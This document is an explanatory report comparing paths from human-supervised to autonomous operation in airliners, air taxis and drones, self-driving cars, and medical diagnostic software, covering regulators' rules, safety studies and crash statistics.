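Pilots already fly alone for short periods. Under European guidance, one pilot may nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes, then needs 20 minutes to recover before taking control. Under the proposals, one pilot would fly alone for two to two and a half hours while the other rested outside the cockpit.

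### The study for EASA

EASA commissioned a consortium led by NLR to find out whether one pilot in cruise could be as safe as two. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes how the researchers listed what a normal crew does in situations ranging from a routine handover to an engine failure, then worked out how each would change with one pilot absent. They drew on earlier studies, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments, one on sleep and boredom in an A320 simulator and the other on normal flight and failures in an A350 simulator.

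**Incapacitation.** A second pilot usually notices if the first becomes ill. In a 1971 simulation, colleagues took 90 seconds on average to detect a subtle incapacitation. A flight attendant who checked the cockpit every 15 minutes would take seven and a half minutes on average to discover it, and cargo flights have no flight attendants. The researchers found no instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation.

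The estimated probability of sudden, complete incapacitation among pilots aged 55 to 65 is around one in a million. If that is a rate per flight hour, and the aircraft would crash if the backup also failed, the backup can fail at most once in every 1,000 incapacitations to meet the limit of one catastrophe per billion flight hours. The backup includes the monitor, the autopilot and a colleague who has to wake up and reach the cockpit.

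Pilots flying alone in an A320 simulator found the workload comfortable, but 80% of crews reported high fatigue and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Waking the other pilot doesn't immediately restore a full crew, because grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes. Crews handled an engine fire equally well after an interrupted rest, but the test was small, and the rested pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. Crews also said they found it hard to work as a team again.

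A sudden loss of cabin pressure leaves even less time. At 35,000 feet, a person may have only 15 to 30 seconds to act usefully, and in that time the resting pilot would have to wake up, understand the danger and put on a mask.

During a simulated medical emergency, pilots who called their colleague back early had a lower workload than those who waited. One pilot, while alone, chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned. The researchers thought software could check some predictable tasks but knew of nothing that could replace a colleague's checks across the whole job.

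The study also noted that healthy pilots use the toilet about every two hours and that a pilot flying alone could not leave the seat.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that cruising with one pilot is as safe as with two, which is a weaker conclusion than that one-pilot cruise is unsafe. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of several planned systems, and EASA stresses that the study took present cockpits as its reference. But the missing details can't count as proof of equal safety, which an applicant has to provide.

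### What EASA decided

*EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reported in January 2025, before the study came out, that EASA had moved its decision from 2027 to 2030. After the study, EASA said it would focus on "smart cockpit" technology for two-pilot flights, such as systems that reduce workload or monitor alertness. Any later proposal for smaller crews would depend on data from using it on those flights. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) lists even the smart-cockpit rulemaking as on hold at the end of October 2025.

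This is staged certification, and it suits some of the equipment well. An alertness monitor can run while there are still two pilots on the flight deck, so engineers can compare its warnings with what the other pilot noticed. Drowsiness is common enough to provide plenty of cases, but sudden incapacitation is much rarer. At one case per million flight hours, a fleet flying ten million hours a year would produce about ten cases a year.

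Flights with two pilots are a limited test of software meant to replace cross-checking, because the second pilot will catch many errors before the software does. They also don't test how well a lone pilot copes while a resting colleague wakes up, so that part of the safety case would still depend on simulators.

### Manufacturers and unions

According to Travel Tomorrow, Airbus argues that new technology would let crews organise their time in the cockpit better and balance work and rest. AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase* adds that manufacturers see smaller crews as an answer to pilot shortages, and that lone pilots would have to meet higher standards of experience and health. The argument about rest is reasonable, since a pilot who has slept for two hours in a bunk may land the aircraft better than one who has spent the whole night in a seat.

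The unions think the aim is to save money. Rutten and colleagues expected little economic benefit unless regulators also let crews work longer hours, and found no sign of such a change. If regulators did allow it, pilots could lose some of the benefit of the extra rest.

*RCO Update The Fight to Keep Two Pilots on the Flight Deck* (Francis, 2025) sets out ALPA's position that every airliner needs at least two qualified, rested pilots on the flight deck at all times. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, told ICAO that automation should support two pilots and cannot compensate for the absence of one. ALPA's main experimental evidence comes from simulator research by NASA and the FAA. ALPA's *Two Pilots on Every Flight Deck are Critical* reports that pilots flying alone made more errors, dropped tasks and used checklists less. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the researchers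 wanted to measure what pilots contribute so designers could identify useful automation, eventually including automation for smaller crews. The results are good evidence against removing a pilot from current cockpits, but weaker evidence against flying with one pilot in a cockpit designed for that.

Both sides can use the evidence on fatigue. The German article *ECA sieht kaum Fortschritte beim Ermüdungsmanagement der Airlines* (October 2026) describes a union survey in which three in four European pilots reported having briefly fallen asleep in the cockpit. A manufacturer could argue that pilots therefore need proper rest during flight. The unions can reply that when one of two pilots dozes off, the other is usually awake, but a lone pilot who dozes off leaves nobody in charge. The unions have the better argument until someone can show that an alertness monitor works. Dubois's *Single-Pilot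 Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* suggests that without regulatory support, advanced automation such as Airbus's DragonFly may stay in research for years.

### New aircraft, with and without a pilot

Developers of small electric aircraft that take off vertically don't have to remove anyone from an existing cockpit. Joby and Archer, two American companies, plan to start air-taxi services with a pilot on board, but both have prepared for later automation. In 2024, Joby bought the autonomy division of Xwing, which had been automating Cessna Caravans. Archer agreed in 2023 to use technology from Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary, in any future self-flying version of its aircraft.

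Wisk is designing its aircraft from the start to fly without a pilot on board, as the Chinese company EHang did. Reliable Robotics is adding automation to the Caravan, a single-engine turboprop that many operators use for cargo, so that a remote pilot can supervise it.

| Aircraft | Human role in the planned or approved service | Approvals at the end of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joby S4 | Pilot on board with four passengers | US air carrier certificate (2022), no type certificate |
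| Archer Midnight | Pilot on board with four passengers | US air carrier certificate (2024), no type certificate |
| Wisk Generation 6 | Supervisor on the ground, with up to three aircraft each | No type certificate; first flight in December 2025 |
| EHang EH216-S | Ground staff monitor flights on preset routes; the two passengers have no controls | Chinese type certificate (2023), production certificate (2024) and certificates for two operators (2025) |
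| Reliable Robotics Caravan | Remote pilot supervises | FAA acceptance of its certification plan (2023), no approval of the finished system |

A type certificate approves the design of an aircraft, while an air carrier certificate approves a company to run commercial flights. Joby and Archer could therefore carry paying passengers in conventional aircraft but not yet in their own designs.

China's certification of EHang's aircraft shows that a regulator can certify a pilotless passenger aircraft before a piloted version has been in service. But the approval covers only short, low-altitude flights along routes that the operator has prepared, and the first operating certificates were for sites in Guangzhou and Hefei. Neither the FAA nor EASA had accepted the Chinese certificate by the end of 2025, so the certificate doesn't show that EHang's evidence would satisfy them.

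### What needs new proof when the pilot leaves

Traffic detection is the most obvious gap. With no pilot looking out, the detector must also find aircraft without transponders, and must either start the turn itself or warn someone on the ground in time. This moves it from role (a) or (b) to role (c) or (d), which brings the difficult task of showing how often it misses an aircraft on a collision course.

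Air traffic controllers normally speak to pilots by radio. A remote pilot can relay her voice through the aircraft or use a ground connection, but the developer has to show that the delay is acceptable and that controllers know what the aircraft will do if they can't reach her. If software interpreted the instructions by itself, the developer would have to prove separately that it does so safely, because mishearing an altitude can be as dangerous as failing to detect another aircraft.

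Emergency decisions are harder to list in advance. Someone has to choose between a distant airport and a nearby field after a battery fault, or respond to smoke in the cabin that no sensor has reported. Emergency autoland handles only a small part of this, whereas a pilotless air taxi would have to handle all such events in normal operation. It would also have no crew on board to calm or restrain a passenger.

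Relying on a remote human makes the data link part of the safety case. Suppose an aircraft needs a remote decision to avoid a crash once in 10,000 hours, and the link is down 0.1% of the time. If the two are independent, link outages would cause a crash once in ten million hours, a rate 100 times the limit for a catastrophic condition. The rate would be higher if a thunderstorm both created the emergency and blocked the signal. Developers therefore have to make the aircraft safe on its own whenever the link fails, which means the remote human can't be the main defence against anything urgent.

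Several aircraft under one supervisor may also need help at the same time. If each of three aircraft needs attention for two minutes an hour at random times, then while the supervisor is helping one, there is about a 7% chance that at least one of the others also needs help. That may be tolerable if the aircraft can wait, but a storm or a software fault could affect all three at once. A supervisor who rarely flies by hand will also lose skill. EASA classes this kind of remote supervision as Level 3, for which the guidance is still a draft.

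### Why a piloted design may not lead to a pilotless one

Starting with a pilot lets the developer earn money sooner, and much of what it proves about the airframe, batteries and motors remains valid after the pilot is removed. Some of the automation also carries over. No pilot could adjust the speed of each rotor by hand, so the flight-control computers in these aircraft already have to stabilise them without human help.

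Removing the pilot causes problems wherever the safety case relied on one. Suppose a navigation fault sends the aircraft towards a building, and the developer persuades the FAA to classify the fault as major because the pilot will correct it. Without the pilot, the fault becomes catastrophic, so no single failure may cause it and the software must meet level A. The developer might have to add a second navigation system, find room and electrical power for it, and redevelop the software. A company that designs the aircraft to fly without a pilot meets these requirements at the beginning, when changing the layout is cheaper.

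Flying with a pilot may not supply the missing evidence either, because pilots prevent some of the situations the automation would have to handle alone. A developer can reduce this problem by installing the sensors for pilotless flight early and running the software in shadow operation. That adds weight and cost to an aircraft that already has a pilot, so a company short of money may put it off.

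Joby and Archer also have a strong financial incentive to replace the pilot with a fifth passenger, which would give them 25% more seats to sell and save a salary. But that incentive doesn't make the original design suitable for flying without a pilot. Under the FAA's rules for changed products, removing the pilot would almost certainly count as a significant change, so the developer would have to meet current requirements for every area the change affects. As a result, the pilotless version could be a largely new aircraft.

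Reliable Robotics avoids some of these problems by starting with the Caravan, an aircraft whose engine and airframe have been in service for decades. If the aircraft malfunctions, engineers at least know that the automation is the new part. Cargo flights also risk fewer lives on board, but they pose the same danger to people on the ground as passenger flights. The company flew a Caravan with nobody on board in November 2023, which was a useful demonstration, but a single flight provides almost no evidence of reliability.

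### Starting with drones

Drones let regulators start with no pilot on board and much less at stake. The FAA's Part 107 rules, in force since 2016, generally require the remote pilot of a small drone to keep it in sight. National Law Review's *Drone Farms and Sky Rights* explains that operators who want to fly beyond that range need individual waivers, which are complex to obtain.

According to ExecutiveGov's *FAA Expands BEYOND Program to Advance Drone Operations*, participants in the first phase of the FAA's BEYOND programme made more than 70,000 flights, over 48,000 of them beyond visual line of sight. The FAA says the data informed its new general rule for such flights. These trials can show how often links fail or operators intervene, but even 48,000 flights without a collision would rule out only a collision rate above about one in 16,000 flights.

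The FAA proposed a new rule, Part 108, in August 2025. It would cover drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg) and flying no higher than 400 feet above the ground. Automation would fly the drone while a "flight coordinator" watched and could intervene through simple commands. Nobody involved would need a pilot's licence. Responsibility would move from an individual pilot to the operating company, and manufacturers would declare that their drones met accepted standards instead of obtaining type certificates. The proposal therefore does not require operators to go through a stage where a person flies the drone by hand.

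The proposal also sets looser requirements for detecting traffic than a passenger aircraft could expect. In much of the airspace it covers, a drone would have to give way to aircraft that broadcast their position electronically, but would have right of way over those that don't. Pilots' groups objected because a pilot has little chance of seeing a small drone in time to avoid it. Making drones avoid every aircraft would be expensive for drone companies, because each drone would need a camera or radar good enough to find them all. The proposal does require this over the most densely populated areas and in the busiest controlled airspace.

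*FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the rule was still not final. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs had been reviewing it since 10 July, with a deadline of 7 December. The dispute over right of way continued.

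## Driver assistance and driverless cars

Car companies have tried both starting with supervised automation and skipping it. Nobody can yet make that comparison for airliners. Tesla sells cars that steer themselves while the owner watches, and is now trying to remove the need to watch. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, decided not to sell supervised driving and runs taxis with nobody at the wheel.

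### Who drives, who watches and who takes over

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. The levels differ in whether the driver or the system steers and controls the speed, watches the road, and steps in when something goes wrong.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
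| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system share the work | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | A person, when the system asks |
| 4, high automation | System, in declared conditions | System | System |
| 5, full automation | System, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

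At Level 2, the driver supervises the automation. At Level 3 she may stop watching, but Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* explains that she becomes a "fallback-ready user", who has to resume driving on request. Level 2 is more demanding in one respect, because the car may make a mistake without asking her for help.

The levels describe roles and do not imply that products should reach the market in any particular order. They apply to individual features rather than whole cars, so the same car can be at Level 2 on a motorway and Level 0 in a side street. They also do not measure how much authority the automation has. Automatic emergency braking acts without the driver's consent, but a car with no other automation is still at Level 0 because SAE's scale covers only sustained driving.

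The gradual route starts with warnings and automatic braking. Manufacturers then add systems that hold the car's speed and keep it in its lane under the driver's supervision, and eventually stop requiring supervision. On the direct route, a company tests its cars with employees behind the wheel, removes them in one district, and expands from there. Both routes include supervised driving, but the direct route uses trained staff whose job is to watch, while the gradual route relies on customers making everyday trips.

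### Why Google's project gave up on supervised driving

The Google project originally considered the gradual route. Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes a trial in the autumn of 2012, in which Google employees from outside the team used self-driving Lexus cars for the motorway part of their commute. They drove to the motorway themselves, settled into a lane and switched the system on. The team told them the technology was at an early stage and that they had to pay attention all the time. They signed forms promising to do so and knew a camera was filming them.

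The commuters liked the system. One woman said she now had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work. But they had promised to pay attention, and they didn't. At 65 miles per hour, one of them turned around and searched the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone.

The team considered ways of keeping drivers engaged. In one study it cited, drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely. In another, some took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert, long enough to cover more than a quarter of a mile at motorway speed. The team decided instead to build cars that need no human intervention. It also wanted to serve people who can't drive and so couldn't supervise a car.

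The company published this account of its own decision three years later, without saying how many volunteers took part or how often their attention lapsed. Still, the volunteers had every reason to behave well, and their lapses fit the laboratory evidence on how people monitor reliable automation. The trial is good evidence that instructions and a signature don't make drivers pay attention. It doesn't show whether a car that checked the driver's eyes and switched itself off could have done better.

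### Tesla's case for starting with supervision

The best argument for Tesla's route is that difficult situations are rare. A few hundred test cars would need years to encounter enough examples of a mattress on the motorway or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. The customer fleet encounters such situations every day, on roads and in weather that no test team would have chosen. Tesla can collect recordings from the moments before drivers took over, train a new version of the software on them and send it to the whole fleet over the air. The owners pay for the cars and supervise the software. If drivers crash less often with the software than without it, using it also prevents injuries while Tesla is still improving it.

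Like advisory flights, supervised miles are better for improving a system than for measuring how safe it would be without supervision. Tesla also doesn't learn of every crash. Investigators at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, found that Tesla mostly received data on crashes that had set off airbags or other explosive safety devices, which happens in about 18% of the crashes police record. Frequent updates also leave less driving experience with each version, as they would for the traffic detector. Teslarati's *Tesla Robotaxi will be a 24/7 service* (2026) describes the next major version as having roughly ten times as many parameters as earlier ones, so experience with the old software may not carry over well.

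Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors on board. By December it was testing cars there with nobody inside, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Robotaxi goes driverless as Musk confirms Safety Monitor removal testing* (2025). Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) gives the fleet's total as 380,000 unsupervised miles in late July 2026 and one million by 3 September, an increase that followed Tesla's decision to remove the monitors from most of its taxis outside the San Francisco Bay Area. That month Tesla also began public rides in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, and it brought the car to Dallas on 19 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026).

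Tesla reported a total of nearly two million unsupervised miles by the end of September. UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026), relaying a report by Electrek, adds that the taxis mainly use low-speed routes in parts of six metropolitan areas. Customers' own cars may drive unsupervised from the second quarter of 2027, but only as part of Tesla's taxi network and inside its zones. Cars with an older computer can't support unsupervised driving, even if their owners bought the Full Self-Driving package.

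After years of supervised driving on roads across the country, Tesla removed the supervisor much as Waymo had, first using paid monitors and then operating without them in a few limited districts. Tesla took only about a year to go from its first monitored taxi to unsupervised service in several cities. That speed doesn't show how much its customer fleet helped, because Tesla started this step much later than Waymo, when the technology was better for everyone.

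Its unsupervised record is also still short. Tesla said it had no notable incidents in the miles up to July. By Waymo's benchmark for its own cities, human drivers average 3.77 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, or about 1.4 in 380,000 miles. A fleet as safe as those drivers would have about a one-in-four chance of driving that far without such a crash.

### Automatic braking and partial automation

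Crash statistics cover warnings, automatic braking and automatic steering, but researchers have measured them in different ways, so their figures can't be compared directly.

The clearest benefit comes from automatic emergency braking, which acts for only a second or two. In a 2017 study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, Jessica Cicchino compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without the equipment. Cars that only warned the driver ran into the back of another vehicle 27% less often than cars with neither feature, and cars that also braked automatically did so 50% less often. Buyers had often chosen the equipment as an option and may have been more careful drivers, but that probably applies to both equipped groups.

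Giving the warning system authority to brake therefore nearly doubled the benefit, without giving drivers anything new to watch. However, cars with both features were hit from behind 20% more often, presumably because some braked harder than the driver behind expected.

In September 2026 Tesla began extending this kind of brief authority. Teslarati reports that Tesla's supervised driving system can now activate itself during manual driving if a collision is imminent and braking may not be enough. It can then steer and accelerate as well as brake. A needless swerve can cause a worse crash than a needless stop, so the evidence for automatic braking doesn't establish that this feature is safe.

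Partial automation, which steers and controls speed for long periods, has no comparable record of preventing crashes. In 2024, IIHS and an affiliated institute that analyses insurance claims published studies of Nissan and BMW models, which found no convincing evidence that partial automation added to the benefit of crash-avoidance features such as automatic braking. The researchers generally knew which cars had the system but not whether it was on during a crash, and drivers use it most on motorways, where crashes per mile are relatively rare. They could therefore have missed a small benefit or a small harm. The studies weaken the claim that partial automation is already saving lives, but they don't support the claim that it is more dangerous than ordinary driving.

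NHTSA looked more closely at how supervision fails when it investigated Autopilot, Tesla's system for keeping speed and lane, between 2021 and 2024. It analysed 467 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The hazard had been in view for at least five seconds in more than half the cases where investigators could tell how long. They also identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part.

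NHTSA concluded that Tesla's checks on driver engagement were too weak given how freely drivers could use Autopilot. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update that added more warnings, although it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. NHTSA later opened a second inquiry into whether the update was adequate, after more crashes in cars that had received it. The investigators could not calculate a crash rate for Autopilot because they had no matching count of miles driven without trouble.

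The problem extends beyond Tesla's early software. In 2024, IIHS rated the safeguards in 14 partial automation systems and considered only one acceptable and none good. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the NTSB reported in March 2026 on two fatal crashes involving Level 2 systems and blamed drivers who had relied too heavily on the automation. The board also recommended that NHTSA write safety regulations for such systems, which suggests that it didn't consider the drivers the only problem.

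### What Waymo's crash record shows

Waymo's record is the best evidence that a company can skip customer supervision and still end up with a safe car, though its own researchers did much of the analysis. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts that Kusano and colleagues began with 7.1 million driverless miles and later extended the comparison to 56.7 million. In the larger comparison, the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Both Kusano papers passed peer review. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a separate analysis, done with the reinsurer Swiss Re, of liability claims over 25.3 million miles.

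The most independent check came in July 2026, in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. The researchers read the description of each Waymo crash from 2021 to 2024 in four cities and counted those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 in about 50 million driverless miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

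| Comparison | Driverless miles | Compared with | Measure | Waymo's difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | Human benchmarks from earlier research | Crashes with a reported injury | 80% lower |
| Swiss Re claims analysis | 25.3 million | Drivers of all cars | Bodily-injury claims | 92% lower |
| Swiss Re claims analysis | 25.3 million | Drivers of the newest cars | Bodily-injury claims | 90% lower |
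| IIHS, 2021–2024 | About 50 million | Drivers in the same places and years | Police-reportable crashes | 68% lower |
| IIHS, 2021–2024 | About 50 million | Drivers in the same places and years | Injury crashes | 81% lower |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Drivers on similar city streets | Crashes with a reported injury | 82% lower |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Drivers on similar city streets | Crashes with a serious or fatal injury | 95% lower |

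Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. With 64 crashes, the 95% range for Waymo's rate in the IIHS study runs from about 1.0 to 1.6 per million miles, far below the human figure. The results for single cities are less certain. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports two limits of the IIHS study. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the period, and freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. This may understate Waymo's advantage, since freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. The second limit favours Waymo, because its cars often travel empty and fewer people are at risk of injury in a collision. The 68% figure doesn't depend on injuries, so it is the more cautious one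 to quote.

According to Smart Cities Dive, other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did human-driven cars, although a driverless car might avoid hitting others by braking so abruptly that others hit it.

Waymo's figure for serious injuries is impressive but is based on only about three crashes, where average drivers would have had about 58. Deaths are too rare for a useful comparison. Americans have a little more than one road death per 100 million miles, so average driving would produce only about three in the distance Waymo has covered. Waymo says no perfect comparison with human drivers exists, partly because many human crashes are never reported to the police. It corrects its injury figures for this, but has no such correction for serious injuries.

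These results come from Waymo's cars on streets the company mapped in advance, and other driverless cars may do worse. Covington reports that in May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, another developer, after crashes in Texas raised doubts about how its cars change lanes and respond to vehicles and obstacles ahead. Tesla publishes safety figures for supervised driving, but they cover different crashes and roads from Waymo's, and a human is ready to prevent some of the crashes. We therefore can't tell from these records which way of developing driverless cars causes fewer injuries in the process.

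### Approval in the United States

American carmakers certify for themselves that a car meets the federal safety standards, and they don't need federal approval before they sell it. NHTSA can investigate later and order a recall. Since 2021, it has also required companies to report crashes involving Level 2 and driverless systems.

The standards deal mostly with equipment. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for cars that no human will ever drive, and it described whether such a car brakes at the right moment as "an independent question". A company can therefore have more trouble under the standards with a missing pedal than with unproven software. Covington notes that Zoox, whose taxis have no manual controls, needs exemptions from parts of eight standards before it can charge for rides.

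NHTSA withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for automated vehicles in June 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the agency then asked for comments on new voluntary guidance covering subjects such as safety cases and remote assistance. The comment period runs until July 2027.

Some states require companies to introduce driverless cars in stages. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public service. Waymo has driven more than 80 million miles in the San Francisco Bay Area without a human driver, while Tesla's taxis there still carry a safety monitor. Tesla has removed the monitors in Texas.

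### Approval under the United Nations rules

Europe, Japan and many other countries approve each type of vehicle before sale, using shared United Nations regulations that differ according to the human's role. Regulation 171 covers Level 2 systems, which it calls driver control assistance. Highways News' *Autonomous car rules advancing faster than the vehicles themselves, says the UN* reports that it was adopted in February 2024, to take effect that September. The driver remains responsible for driving. The car must monitor her engagement, warn her if she looks away for about five seconds, and then make the warnings stronger. If she still doesn't respond, it slows down and stops. A camera can't detect whether a driver who is looking at the road is thinking about what she sees.

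Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function for motorways. It applied at first only up to 60 km/h, and later amendments raised the limit to 130. The system is responsible for driving while it is on, and the driver for being available. A takeover request works like this:

1. While it drives, the system checks that the driver is in her seat with her belt fastened, and looks for signs that she is available, such as eye movements or use of the controls.
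2. When the car approaches the end of its permitted conditions or detects a fault, it asks her to take over. It must strengthen the request within four seconds if she doesn't respond.
3. The system keeps driving, normally for at least ten seconds, so that she can look around and take the wheel.
4. If she does nothing, the car switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a stop.

At 130 km/h the car covers about 360 metres in those ten seconds, so the driver can serve as the fallback only for problems that the system recognises well in advance. If a lorry suddenly swerves into the lane, the system has to brake or steer by itself. Ten seconds is also less than the 17 that the slowest participants needed in the research Google's team cited, so the automatic stop matters, although stopping in a live motorway lane carries its own risk.

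In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted general rules for automated driving. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that they exclude assisted systems. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a vendor's summary, says they cover systems with and without a fallback user. A system that relies on a fallback user must verify that the user is ready before handing over control, and bring the car to a safe state if the user doesn't respond.

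Connected Automated Driving (2026) quotes the draft's safety standard, which is to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". Waymo's comparisons use average drivers, some of whom are drunk, tired or reading their phones. A car could crash far less often than these drivers and still make mistakes that a careful driver would avoid, so a good crash record alone doesn't show that it meets the standard.

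The rules rely less on fixed tests than Regulation 157 does. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), one of the working group's chairs explains that they depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on pass/fail criteria. This lets regulators assess software that no list of test manoeuvres could cover, but the result then depends on how well they can judge a manufacturer's argument.

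The same requirements exist in two legal forms. Countries that recognise each other's approvals would use Regulation 185. The United Nations (2026) notified these countries of the regulation on 30 July, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. The United States, Canada and China voted for a parallel regulation under another agreement, and each has to bring that regulation into its own law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a country may adopt only parts of the parallel regulation, or notify the forum that it can't adopt any of it.

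| Rules | Who drives | What the human must do | If she doesn't respond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulation 171 | Human, with assistance | Watch the road and correct the system | Warnings, then a controlled stop |
| Regulation 157 | System | Stay available and take over on request | The car stops |
| 2026 rules, with a fallback user | System | Take over on request | The car reaches a safe state |
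| 2026 rules, without a fallback user | System | Nothing | The car never relies on her |

Approval rules don't by themselves decide who pays for a crash or faces prosecution. techAU's *Tesla's Full Self Driving (FSD) finally lives up to its name* (2025), an enthusiast's article, predicts that Tesla will become liable once nobody supervises its cars, but that depends on local law. Once Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 is fully in force, the person in the driving seat of an authorised car will generally be immune from prosecution for how the car drove itself, and a company will be responsible instead.

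The United Nations rules do not require a manufacturer to sell a supervised system before it applies for approval of a driverless one. A company with no Level 2 cars on the road can apply under Regulation 185 if it can make the safety case.

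## Advisory and autonomous systems in medicine

American law doesn't require medical software to start as an adviser either, but it gives developers a strong reason to do so. Some advisory software needs no approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), while software that diagnoses patients by itself must pass a demanding test of its own accuracy.

### Advice that needs no approval

Clinical decision support is software that helps clinicians prevent, diagnose or treat disease. In 2016, Congress removed some of it from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the guidance in force since 29 January, explains how the agency applies the law. Software is exempt only if it passes all four statutory tests:

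1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's laboratory results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it when deciding about a patient.

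The first test does not depend on who makes the decision. A program that marks a possible nodule on an X-ray is a device even if a radiologist studies every image herself, but a program that works from her written report may be exempt. Software that advises patients fails the third test.

Under the fourth test, the FDA also denies the exemption to software for urgent decisions, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease can therefore be exempt from regulation, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours can't.

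The FDA relaxed its approach in January 2026. It still considers that software fails the third test if it gives one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. But it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other tests. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics had argued that some conditions in the 2022 guidance went beyond the statute. The agency made the change without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for a revision of this size.

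### Whether doctors do the review they could do

The fourth test depends on what the developer intends and makes possible. The FDA recommends that developers describe the software's inputs, logic, data and clinical validation, and that the software flag missing patient information. It says some developers may also need usability tests. A developer can do all of this without showing that any doctor reads the explanation.

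Suppose a program recommends an antibiotic to a doctor 30 times a day and is wrong 1% of the time. If a proper check takes three minutes, the doctor spends an hour and a half a day checking and finds one error about every three days. Although she can check every recommendation, she probably won't do so in a busy clinic.

Radiologists sometimes follow bad advice even when they can see the images themselves. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with what they believed was an AI's assessment. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when that assessment was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced graded 82% correctly when it was right and about 46% when it was wrong.

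Doctors can also dismiss advice too readily. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were probably useless, but a doctor who dismisses alerts by habit isn't reviewing them.

The FDA cites automation bias as a reason for the fourth test. A more direct test would be to insert some wrong recommendations into a realistic day's work and count how many the doctors reject.

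### Testing the reader and testing the machine

Developers of aids for radiologists commonly test them in a reader study. A group of radiologists interprets the same set of images with and without the aid, usually weeks apart so that they don't remember the cases. The developer compares the accuracy of the two sets of readings. This tests the radiologist and the aid together, as they will work in the hospital, but under artificial conditions, with a higher proportion of diseased cases than usual and no patients waiting.

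The FDA approved the first software for marking suspicious areas on mammograms in 1998, and American clinics adopted the technology widely. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) then compared about 496,000 mammograms read with such software and 130,000 read without it. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, and specificity was almost identical. Modern AI is much more accurate, but the study is still a good reason to measure how well radiologists and software perform together in ordinary practice.

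Because an autonomous diagnostic system reaches its result without a clinician's interpretation, its developer must compare the software's own answers with an independent reference standard. During the test, the system must be operated by the staff who will use it in practice.

### IDx-DR

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous AI system for diagnosing a disease. It detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff in a primary care clinic photograph both eyes with a specified camera, and the software analyses the photographs without a specialist checking the result. If it detects more than mild retinopathy, it recommends that the patient see an eye specialist; if not, it recommends another screening in 12 months. It gives no diagnosis if the photographs are too poor.

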